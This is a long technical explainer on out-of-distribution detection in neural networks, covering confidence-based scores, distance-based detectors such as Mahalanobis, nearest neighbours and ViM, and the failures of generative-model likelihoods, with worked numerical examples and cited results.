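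Wei and colleagues' remedy, Logit Normalization, rescales every logit vector to the same fixed length before computing the training loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the vector's direction. With the length fixed at 5, for instance, the direction of (2, 1, 0) gives a top probability of 89%, and the best possible direction, (2, −1, −1), gives 99.6%. They normalise only during training and, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out, still score new inputs with the ordinary maximum softmax probability. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) argues that training examples with ambiguous content or labels can still cause overconfidence, because the network has to match the logit vector's direction to a label that fits the picture poorly.

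Growing logits explain why an unfamiliar picture can receive 99% confidence instead of 70%, but they don't fully explain why a detector would rank it as more familiar than a real cat. With two classes, multiplying all the logits by the same factor greater than 1 raises every confidence but leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. The unfamiliar picture must therefore already produce logits like those of a familiar one for the order to be wrong.

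### Features that the labels do not require

Training does not penalize a classifier for discarding information that does not help it tell its classes apart. Suppose the first layer of a very small network passes on only the sum of two input values. The inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both become 1, and no later layer can distinguish them. This is called *feature collapse*. It can lead a network to assign exactly the same confidence to a familiar input and a very different one, even when pixel values are bounded.

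Li and colleagues demonstrated feature collapse with a network trained only on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.54. Training had required the network to distinguish cats only from airplanes and trucks, not from dogs. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' general tendency to confuse new classes with similar known ones at high confidence.

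In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that logit-based detectors, when they work, mainly respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A feature that responds to fur or wheels contributes to the logit of some known class. A new kind of object usually activates fewer such features, so its highest logit is lower. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of those classes had about ten features with a value above 1, while pictures of the other four classes had about six.

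To test whether the missing features belonged to the object itself, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as birds and trains. They blurred the objects in familiar pictures and recorded which features changed, to separate features that depend on the object from those that depend only on the background. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the top logit in 857 pictures of seven new kinds of object. Nearly all the variation in the novelty score came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. In the picture with the lowest top logit, weak responses from these features accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features whose activity normally drops when a familiar object is present accounted for 1.1, and the other object-related features for about 0.2.

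The hypothesis predicts false alarms whenever something hides a familiar object. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The hypothesis also predicts that richer features should help. When they treated ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and another ten as new, the AUROC was 0.76. Training on the remaining 80 classes as well raised it to 0.89, although the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. Some of that gain may be specific to the dataset, because CIFAR-100 contains groups of related classes, so the extra classes can include close relatives of the new ones.

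Under this account, a picture of a dog and an unknown object will look familiar, because the dog alone activates enough features to produce a high logit. Dietterich and Guyer compare the networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper. The kittens grew up surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal lines, and were almost blind to lines in the other direction.

### When the output drifts toward a constant guess

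If unfamiliar inputs activate fewer features, a network's output should depend less on the input as inputs become stranger. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in many networks. The outputs moved toward a constant, which was often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. If 60% of the training pictures are cats and 40% are dogs, the constant guess that minimises the cross-entropy loss is 60% cat and 40% dog. With many equally common classes, the best constant guess has very low confidence.

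Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets, with three loss functions. They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to the constant guess.

Kang and colleagues trace the pattern to the weights and the *biases*, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. A trained layer responds strongly to inputs along a few directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with these directions, so they shrink as they pass through the network, and the biases increasingly determine the output. When they set the features at one of the last layers to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

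The evidence has gaps because the experiments mostly test covariate shift, such as noisy photographs or sketches of known classes, rather than new classes. For the Amazon review dataset, the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the network had classified wrongly, which probably made the pattern look stronger, since wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. They also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool the classifier, the features grew and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. The predictions of a network that estimated people's ages moved toward the constant guess when they blurred the faces, but not when they added speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles.

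This pattern is compatible with the ReLU theorem. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers only inputs of length at most 1, while the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit. Scaling up an input also scales up its features once the ray has reached its last region, but blurring the input or adding noise usually weakens them. Confidence therefore tends to fall when a change removes the patterns the network uses, and to stay high or rise when it preserves or strengthens them. A new class that shares those patterns with a known one, like the dogs among the cats, can also keep confidence high.

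The drift toward a constant guess is also often incomplete. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier whose average confidence was 95% on familiar images, 74% to 80% on four collections of unfamiliar photographs, and 83% on noise. A constant guess over its ten classes would have a confidence of about 10%.

Even so, a system can use the drift to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant guess is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the predictions approached these values and the system abstained more often. On four datasets, this approach earned more reward than an ordinary classifier, by a margin that grew with the shift, but the ordinary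 classifier could not abstain. With these rewards, a classifier should answer only when its top probability is above 80%. Kang and colleagues applied this kind of rule only to a classifier they had first calibrated on the unfamiliar data, as an upper bound.

### Training for low confidence on noise

The most direct remedy is to show the network meaningless images during training and penalise it for being confident about them. In CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with scrambled training images and images of random pixels, which they blurred and adjusted for contrast. Outlier exposure, a related method, uses real images instead.

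A network can learn to be uncertain about the noise images but remain confident about others nearby. *Adversarial confidence enhancing training*, or ACET, searches for the changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that make the network most confident about each noise image, then trains it to be uncertain about the changed image. The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Worst-case noise" comes from a longer search of the same kind at test time.

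| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

ACET made the network uncertain about noise and much less confident about house numbers, without increasing its error on familiar images. It did not help with the near-OOD images from CIFAR-100. The theorem still applies because the network uses ReLUs. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

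### Making the output depend on distance

Changing the architecture can remove the effect the theorem describes. In a *radial basis function* network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − *xᵢ*‖²), one for each training example *xᵢ*, where γ sets how quickly a term fades with distance. Far from every example, the terms and therefore the logits approach 0, so the class probabilities approach equality. Hein and colleagues calculate how far an input must be for the probabilities to be nearly equal. With ten classes, γ = 1 and a total difference of at most 10 between the weights of any two classes, every probability is between 9% and 11% once the input is about 2.2 units from the nearest training example.

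The *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process*, or SNGP, brings this idea to deep networks. It limits how much each layer can stretch its input and uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Together, these help distant inputs keep different features, which counteracts feature collapse. SNGP also replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Such designs are limited because distance between inputs need not match difference in meaning. For example, two photographs of the same dog against different backgrounds can differ in more pixels than photographs of a dog and a cat on the same lawn.

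### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a probability distribution on the weights, whereas an ordinary network uses one value for each weight. The distribution reflects how well the training data determine the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) argues from a theoretical analysis that a Gaussian distribution over the weights fixes the overconfidence of ReLU networks, even if it covers only the last layer.

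In the earlier two-class example, suppose the slope of 0.2 is only an estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Far from the origin, any positive slope gives the first class a probability near 100%, and any negative slope gives it one near 0%. The slope has about an 84% chance of being positive, so the average probability of the first class approaches 84% rather than 100% as the input moves farther out.

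But more training data raises this ceiling by making the weights less uncertain. In simple statistical models, the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Sixteen times as much data would then reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05, and the average probability would approach 99.997%.

Li and colleagues observed this effect when they fitted a Bayesian last layer to features from an ImageNet-trained network to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the distribution over the weights narrowed and the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it performed about as well as a layer with a single value for each weight. They argue that *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about which model is right, is the wrong quantity to measure because it would disappear with unlimited familiar data even though unfamiliar inputs would still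 exist.

The experiment is small and covers only a last layer on fixed features. More data narrows the distribution over a weight only if its feature varies in the training data. If an unfamiliar input activates a feature that was always inactive in training, the weight on that feature remains uncertain and the average confidence can still fall. Feature collapse limits how often this helps, because many unfamiliar inputs activate no such feature. Dietterich and Guyer therefore expect only modest improvements from modelling uncertainty on top of features that detect familiar content, and suggest that ensembles, which combine several networks, would need to vary the features themselves.

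## Does distance from the training examples work better than confidence?

A detector can measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples, instead of using the classifier's confidence. On large image classifiers, the best detectors of this kind usually beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by a wide margin. But the same detector can do well on one network and badly on another of similar accuracy. The original version of the method also sometimes does worse than the MSP on near-OOD inputs.

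### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that needs only a finished classifier and its labelled training examples. The system runs the examples through the network and averages the features of each class, which gives one mean per class. It then subtracts the class mean from each example's features and computes a single *covariance matrix* from the differences. This matrix describes how much the features vary in each direction, and all classes share it. For a new input, the system computes the Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and uses the smallest as the detector score. The squared distance to class *k* is

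MD*ₖ*(z) = (z − μ*ₖ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ*ₖ*),

where z is the input's feature vector, μ*ₖ* is the class mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. If the features vary independently, this amounts to dividing each squared difference by that feature's variance and adding up the results.

Suppose the mean for cats is (0, 0) and the two features have variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean, and (0, 2) is only 2 units away. But their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9/4 = 2.25 and 4/0.25 = 16, so the second point is much farther by this measure. The first is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the second is 4. If the features follow bell curves, about 13% of cats differ from the mean by at least 3 on the first feature, but only about 1 in 16,000 differ by at least 2 on the second.

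If we add a class for dogs with mean (8, 0) and the same variances, the point (4, 0) is halfway between the classes, so a classifier that knows these distributions gives each class a probability of 50%. It gives the point (−20, 0) a probability of almost 100% for cat, because that point is even farther from the dogs than from the cats. MSP therefore ranks the halfway point as more likely to be out-of-distribution. Mahalanobis distance ranks the points the other way, because their squared distances are 4 and 100.

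Lee and colleagues justify the method with a result from statistics. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. But the converse does not hold, because a softmax classifier can also work well on features with other distributions. They also found that assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. This shows that the nearest mean usually belongs to the right class, but not whether the distance to it measures how unusual an input is.

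With CIFAR-10 as the reference distribution and house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the detector had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the MSP. Lee and colleagues then added a small change to the input, as in ODIN, and combined the distances from several layers of the network. This lowered the FPR95 to 3.6%, compared with 13.5% for ODIN.

However, they tuned these additions on 1,000 of the unfamiliar images. When they instead tuned them on familiar images altered to fool the classifier, the FPR95 was 24.2%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the same change raised the FPR95 from 8.1% to 58.1%, which was still better than the MSP's 79.7%.

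### Subtracting a background distance

The Mahalanobis detector has more trouble with near-OOD inputs. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.75, lower than the MSP's 0.80.

The squared distance is a sum with one term for each direction in feature space. Each term is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the class mean in that direction, which averages about 1 for familiar inputs. With 1,024 features, the sum averages about 1,024 for these inputs, with a standard deviation of about 45 under the Gaussian model. If an unfamiliar input differs in only a few directions, the increase in the sum can be too small to distinguish from this variation.

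Ren and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with two classes. The class means were −1 and 1 on the first of 1,024 features and 0 on all the others, and every feature had a standard deviation of 0.25. The unfamiliar inputs were centred on −3 and 3 on the first feature, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, and matched the familiar inputs on the rest. The first feature alone separates the two groups perfectly, but it adds only about 64 to the squared distance, and the distance had an AUROC of 0.83.

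Their correction, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts a background distance:

RMD*ₖ*(z) = MD*ₖ*(z) − MD₀(z).

MD₀ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian that the system fits to all the training examples, regardless of class. The detector score is again the smallest value over the classes.

In the simulation, the two classes have the same mean and spread on the last 1,023 features, so the class distance and the background distance nearly cancel there. On the first feature, the background has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1.06. An unfamiliar input at 3 therefore scores 64 − 8.5 = 55.5, and a familiar input at 1 scores 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The AUROC rose to 1.00.

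The correction can also remove useful evidence. If an unfamiliar input differed from the familiar ones only on the second feature, which does not distinguish the classes, the two distances would again cancel and the detector would miss the input.

On real data, the correction mainly brought the detector up to the level of the MSP. The AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 0.88 to 0.90 with the datasets swapped, where the MSP reached 0.89. The largest gain was for a network that classified DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria. The AUROC for detecting sequences from 60 other classes rose from 0.53 to 0.69, slightly above the MSP's 0.67. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirms that the plain distance detects near-OOD images poorly, and reports that adjusting the covariance matrix improves both the plain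 and the relative version.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis detector goes wrong if the features of a class do not form a single cluster. Suppose the features of dog photographs form two clusters with an empty gap between them. Their mean then lies in the gap, and the detector treats an input there as a typical dog. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that the features of trained networks did not follow a Gaussian distribution within each class.

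Their detector makes no assumption about how the features of each class are distributed. It stores the features of every training example, computes the Euclidean distance from a new input to each of them, and uses the distance to the *k*-th nearest as its score. They set *k* to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Setting *k* above 1 prevents a single stray training example from making nearby inputs look familiar.

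The detector first divides every feature vector by its length, so that the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them. The vectors (6, 8) and (3, 4) point in the same direction but are 5 units apart, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) are only 1.4 units apart. After the division, the first two both become (0.6, 0.8), and (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), about 0.28 away. Sun and colleagues found that, without such adjustments, nearest-neighbour distances worked poorly on the features of a standard classifier.

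In tests on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets was 57.7% for the MSP, 38.0% for the energy score, 37.9% for the Mahalanobis detector and 29.2% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector was uneven, with an FPR95 of 9.2% for house numbers but 83.5% for photographs of places, where the MSP had 62.5%. Its average AUROC, 0.865, was also lower than the MSP's 0.909.

### ViM

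A logit-based detector cannot use information that the network discards when it computes the logits. Suppose a network has three features and the third has a weight of 0 for every class. The features (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) then produce identical logits, even if the third feature never exceeds 1 on familiar inputs. A score based only on features would differ between the two, but it may ignore which class the input resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed *virtual-logit matching* (ViM), which combines information from the features and the logits.

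ViM first finds the directions in which the training features extend the most, which form the *principal space*. It measures the features from an origin that removes the constants from the logit formula. As *In or Out?* (2023) summarises the idea, meaningful features should lie in this space, while the features of unfamiliar inputs should also extend outside it. An input's *residual* is the length of the part of its features that lies outside the space.

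ViM then multiplies the residual by a constant α and uses the result as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class. The constant is the average maximum logit of the training examples divided by their average residual, so that the new logit has a similar size to the others. The detector score is the softmax probability of the virtual class.

Suppose the average maximum logit is 10 and the average residual is 0.5, so α is 20. An input with the logits (10, 2, 1) and a residual of 0.4 gets a virtual logit of 8 and a score of about 0.12. Another input with the same logits but a residual of 0.8 gets a virtual logit of 16 and a score of about 0.998. The MSP and the energy score are the same for both inputs. Wang and colleagues show that ViM ranks inputs in the same order as α times the residual minus the energy score, so it is the energy score with a correction for unusual features.

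On one ImageNet network, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.909 over four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.866 for the best of the other methods. The residual alone did worse on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fine differences between classes, which the residual cannot use because it ignores the classes.

### What each detector must store and compute

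The table compares the four methods for a network with 1,000 classes, 1,024 features and one million training images.

| Detector | What it stores | Numbers stored | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means, one covariance matrix | 2.1 million | Distance to 1,000 means |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus a background mean and covariance | 3.1 million | One more distance |
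| Nearest neighbours | Features of every training image | 1 billion | Search for the *k* nearest |
| ViM | Directions outside the principal space, origin, α | At most about 1 million | One projection and a softmax |

Sun and colleagues point out that approximate methods can search billions of images for neighbours in milliseconds. They also warn that inverting a covariance matrix can be numerically unstable, and both Mahalanobis detectors require this step. The Mahalanobis detectors also need training labels to compute the class means, whereas the other two need only the training images and the trained network.

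### The effect of feature length

Two networks can have similar accuracy and still give very different Mahalanobis results. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two vision transformers on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images screened to exclude familiar objects. The FPR95 was 58.2% for SwinV2-B, which has an ImageNet accuracy of 87.1%, and 31.3% for a version of ViT-B/16 with an accuracy of 84.5%.

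They trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, nearly all the vectors would have about the same length. ViT-B/16 came close to this, but in SwinV2-B the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Inputs with short vectors got low distances and inputs with long vectors got high ones, whether the inputs were familiar or not. Many of the unfamiliar images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them.

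Sharing one covariance matrix across classes contributes to the problem because it ignores differences in how widely the classes vary. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 on some feature, so the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An input 3 units from the mean of the narrow class is three of that class's standard deviations away, but its squared distance under the shared variance is 9/5 = 1.8. A member of the wide class 6 units from its mean is only two standard deviations away, but its squared distance is 36/5 = 7.2.

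*Mahalanobis++* divides each feature vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. This made the classes' spreads more alike in SwinV2-B and reduced its FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also fixed a failure on very simple images. A picture of a single colour activates few features, so its feature vector is short and the plain detector tends to accept it. On 17 kinds of synthetic image from *In or Out?*, the plain detector had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 5, 10 or 14 kinds, depending on the network. Mahalanobis++ stayed below 10% on all of them.

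Short feature vectors tend to produce small logits, which make an input look unfamiliar under the energy score, while the same vectors make it look familiar under the plain Mahalanobis detector. Normalising the vectors prevents the Mahalanobis detector's error, but it also discards their length, which can be useful evidence.

Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis detector on 41 of the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied little. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared many of the same detectors on 12 transformer networks. The table gives the average FPR95 over the same five unfamiliar datasets.

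| Detector | Müller and Hein, 44 networks | Janiak and colleagues, 12 networks |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 38.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 36.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | 36.1% |

Distance clearly beats confidence in both comparisons. The ranking among the distance methods is less stable. Nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 but did not keep that lead, and in Müller and Hein's tests, Mahalanobis++ beat nearest neighbours on all 44 networks. Even the method with the best average in the table accepts about a third of the unfamiliar images.

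Janiak and colleagues tested whether full normalisation is the best choice. They divided each vector by its length raised to a power β, so β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives every vector a length of 1. For example, a vector of length 16 shrinks to 4 at β = 0.5 and grows to 64 at β = −0.5. They tried values from −2 to 2 and found that the best β varied widely between networks and between unfamiliar datasets. For some combinations the best β was negative, which exaggerates the differences in length.

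They choose β from familiar data alone, because the unfamiliar inputs are not available in advance. Their rule multiplies the number of directions in which an example's close neighbours spread out by how steeply the variance within classes falls from the most variable direction to the least. It picks the β at which this product has its clearest peak or trough. This reduced the average FPR95 only slightly, from 36.0% for full normalisation to 35.3%. The reasoning behind the rule is also incomplete, because a lower product goes with better detection across networks, but the rule often picks a peak within a single network. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also normalise features only partly, and they tune the power on artificial unfamiliar examples made from familiar ones.

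### Why the results depend on the network

The distances depend on which layer supplies the features. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of a CIFAR-10 network often separated Tiny ImageNet and scene photographs from the familiar images better than the final features did. Earlier layers retain more detail about the individual picture, but that detail could make a detector flag a blurred or unusually lit dog that the classifier would label correctly. Combining layers also requires a weight for each one, which Lee and colleagues had to tune. Researchers have since mostly used only the features just before the logits.

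The training recipe can matter more than the architecture. Müller and Hein compare four versions of ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection, but with different procedures. The plain Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 ranged from 25.7% to 54.2%, and was highest for the most accurate version. Normalisation narrowed the range to between 27.5% and 38.2%. Longer training can also make the plain detector worse. In the DNA experiment by Ren and colleagues, its AUROC fell from 0.66 after 50,000 steps to 0.53 after 500,000, while the network's accuracy on test sequences rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. Choosing the more accurate version would therefore give a worse plain detector, whereas the relative distance improved along with accuracy.

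*Contrastive training* pulls the features of same-class examples together and pushes those of different classes apart. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's average FPR95 from 29.2% to 11.1%, and a Mahalanobis detector reached 16.5% on the same features. Contrastive training improved both detectors by more than the difference between them. But it does not help every version of the distance. On a contrastively trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, Müller and Hein report an FPR95 of 95.5% for the plain Mahalanobis detector and 44.5% for Mahalanobis++.

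Pretrained networks also contain many features that are irrelevant to the classes in the task. Ren and colleagues tested how well a general-purpose language model could be used to detect user requests outside a fixed list of supported types. Before training on the supported requests, the AUROC was 0.75 for the plain distance and 0.92 for the relative one. After training, both reached 0.98. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training removed most of the irrelevant features, leaving little for the background distance to correct.

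It is hard to know in advance which directions are irrelevant. Dividing by the variance gives the most weight to directions in which familiar inputs barely vary. If the variance is 0.01, a deviation of only 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance. The extra weight helps if unfamiliar inputs deviate in that direction, but otherwise it only adds noise. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Ren and colleagues found nearly all the useful differences in the 120 directions with the most variance. But with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Janiak and colleagues separated unfamiliar images best by using mainly the directions with the least variance. A rule that keeps only the high-variance directions, or only the low-variance ones, would therefore fail on some networks.

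None of these corrections can undo feature collapse, because inputs with the same features also get the same distances.

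## Can a model of the data's probability spot what does not belong?

A classifier's features can omit whatever makes an input unfamiliar, because predicting the labels does not require that information. A *generative model* learns from the inputs without labels. It estimates their density p(x), and the value for a particular input is that input's *likelihood*. A detector can reject inputs with a low likelihood, as Bishop proposed in 1994, because a classifier has probably seen too few training examples in a low-density region to decide reliably there. This method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Because the total probability must be 1, a model also cannot raise the density of every image at once.

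### House numbers that look more familiar than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, a *normalizing flow*. A flow uses a chain of reversible steps to turn an image x into a vector f(x) of the same size, which should look like a sample from a standard Gaussian distribution. The likelihood is

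log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_Z is the Gaussian density and the last term measures how much f stretches the space around x.

The results are in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, a set of house numbers) |
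| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned a typical house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for the house numbers, so a few outliers did not cause the result. The gap existed throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with two other kinds of generative model: a PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one at a time, and a variational autoencoder, which reconstructs images from a compressed code.

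In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) report an AUROC of 0.055 for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.945 but would not solve the problem in general, because the original score had an AUROC of 0.99 when they trained Glow on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10.

### A narrow distribution inside a wide one

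Nalisnick and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the spread of the pixel values. Suppose a model is a standard Gaussian in one dimension, so log p(x) is a constant minus x²/2. The x²/2 term lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.5 for data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but by only 0.125 for data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. The narrower data therefore have a higher average log-likelihood than the data the model describes.

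SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixel values vary less in every colour channel. Because of this, a quadratic approximation of the log-likelihood predicts a higher value for SVHN whatever the flow's parameters, provided that the flow stretches space equally for all inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow with this restriction, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN. When they made images greyer, which reduces the variance, the likelihoods rose.

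The approximation is crude and does not cover the ordinary Glow model, whose stretching term varies between images. In that model, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the stretching term outweighed it.

A similar effect can reverse a distance score. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) used features from a language model to compare ironic tweets with a reference group of other tweets. The ironic tweets had a centre farther from the reference but clustered more tightly, and the distance score had an AUROC of 0.435, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

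### Density and typicality

In some distributions, samples almost never fall near the point of highest density. A standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin, which here equals its squared Mahalanobis distance, is the sum of 1,000 terms that each average 1. Samples therefore lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin, with about 95% between 30.2 and 33.0. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density 31.6 away, but the region around the origin has so little volume that it contains almost no probability.

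The *typical set* contains the inputs that satisfy

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the *entropy*, the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, and ε is a tolerance. A follow-up from Nalisnick's group, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), suggests that house numbers resemble the point at the origin, with a high density but outside the typical set. The model's likelihoods could then be correct, and the mistake would be to reject only low ones. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also concludes that the failures do not prove the models are miscalibrated.

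A competing explanation is that the estimated density is wrong. Suppose the data form two narrow clusters near −1 and 1, but the model can only fit a single bell curve. The best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density peaks at 0, where there are no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses a similar example and argues that models of images are probably misspecified too.

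Nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 images, so researchers cannot use it to settle the matter. But a model can fit the training images well without giving house numbers a higher likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, the house-number dataset, and it separated the two clearly. They also prove that for any model with a bounded density, there is another with the same density at every training example and an arbitrarily high density at any finite set of other images. This second model takes probability from elsewhere and concentrates it in tiny regions around those images. Both models have the same training likelihood, so it cannot determine which unfamiliar images receive a high density. That depends on the model's *inductive biases*, the tendencies that come from its architecture and training procedure.

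### What a flow learns about images

Glow and RealNVP, another flow, consist of *coupling layers*. Each layer leaves some pixel values unchanged and uses them to predict the others. It subtracts the prediction and magnifies the remainder. If the prediction is accurate, the layer can magnify the remainder a lot without moving it far from the centre of the Gaussian, which raises the likelihood.

A model can often predict a pixel accurately from its neighbours alone. A pixel surrounded by black pixels is usually black, whether the picture shows a shirt or a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of digits well. This also explains why simple images tend to have high likelihoods. In the tests by Nalisnick and colleagues, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

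If this account is right, making local prediction harder should improve detection. Kirichenko and colleagues restricted how much information the prediction networks could pass on, and the flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change helped a flow trained on the celebrity photographs in CelebA, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than the faces.

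They also trained RealNVP on features from an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels. The AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.06 to 0.73 with CIFAR-10 as the reference distribution, and from 0.06 to more than 0.99 with CelebA. The features still had 1,792 dimensions, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. But the classifier was trained on labelled images, so this approach loses part of the original method's appeal.

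### Subtracting what familiar and unfamiliar inputs share

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the likelihood of an image under a clothing model depended strongly on its share of black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. They treat an input as a background part plus a part with meaningful content, and assume that the two are independent. To cancel the background, they train a second model and compute

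LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the density under the second model. This background model has the same architecture, but it learns from copies of the training inputs in which random values replace some of the originals, usually 10% to 20%. The replacements are meant to destroy the content while preserving the general statistics. A low ratio indicates an unfamiliar input.

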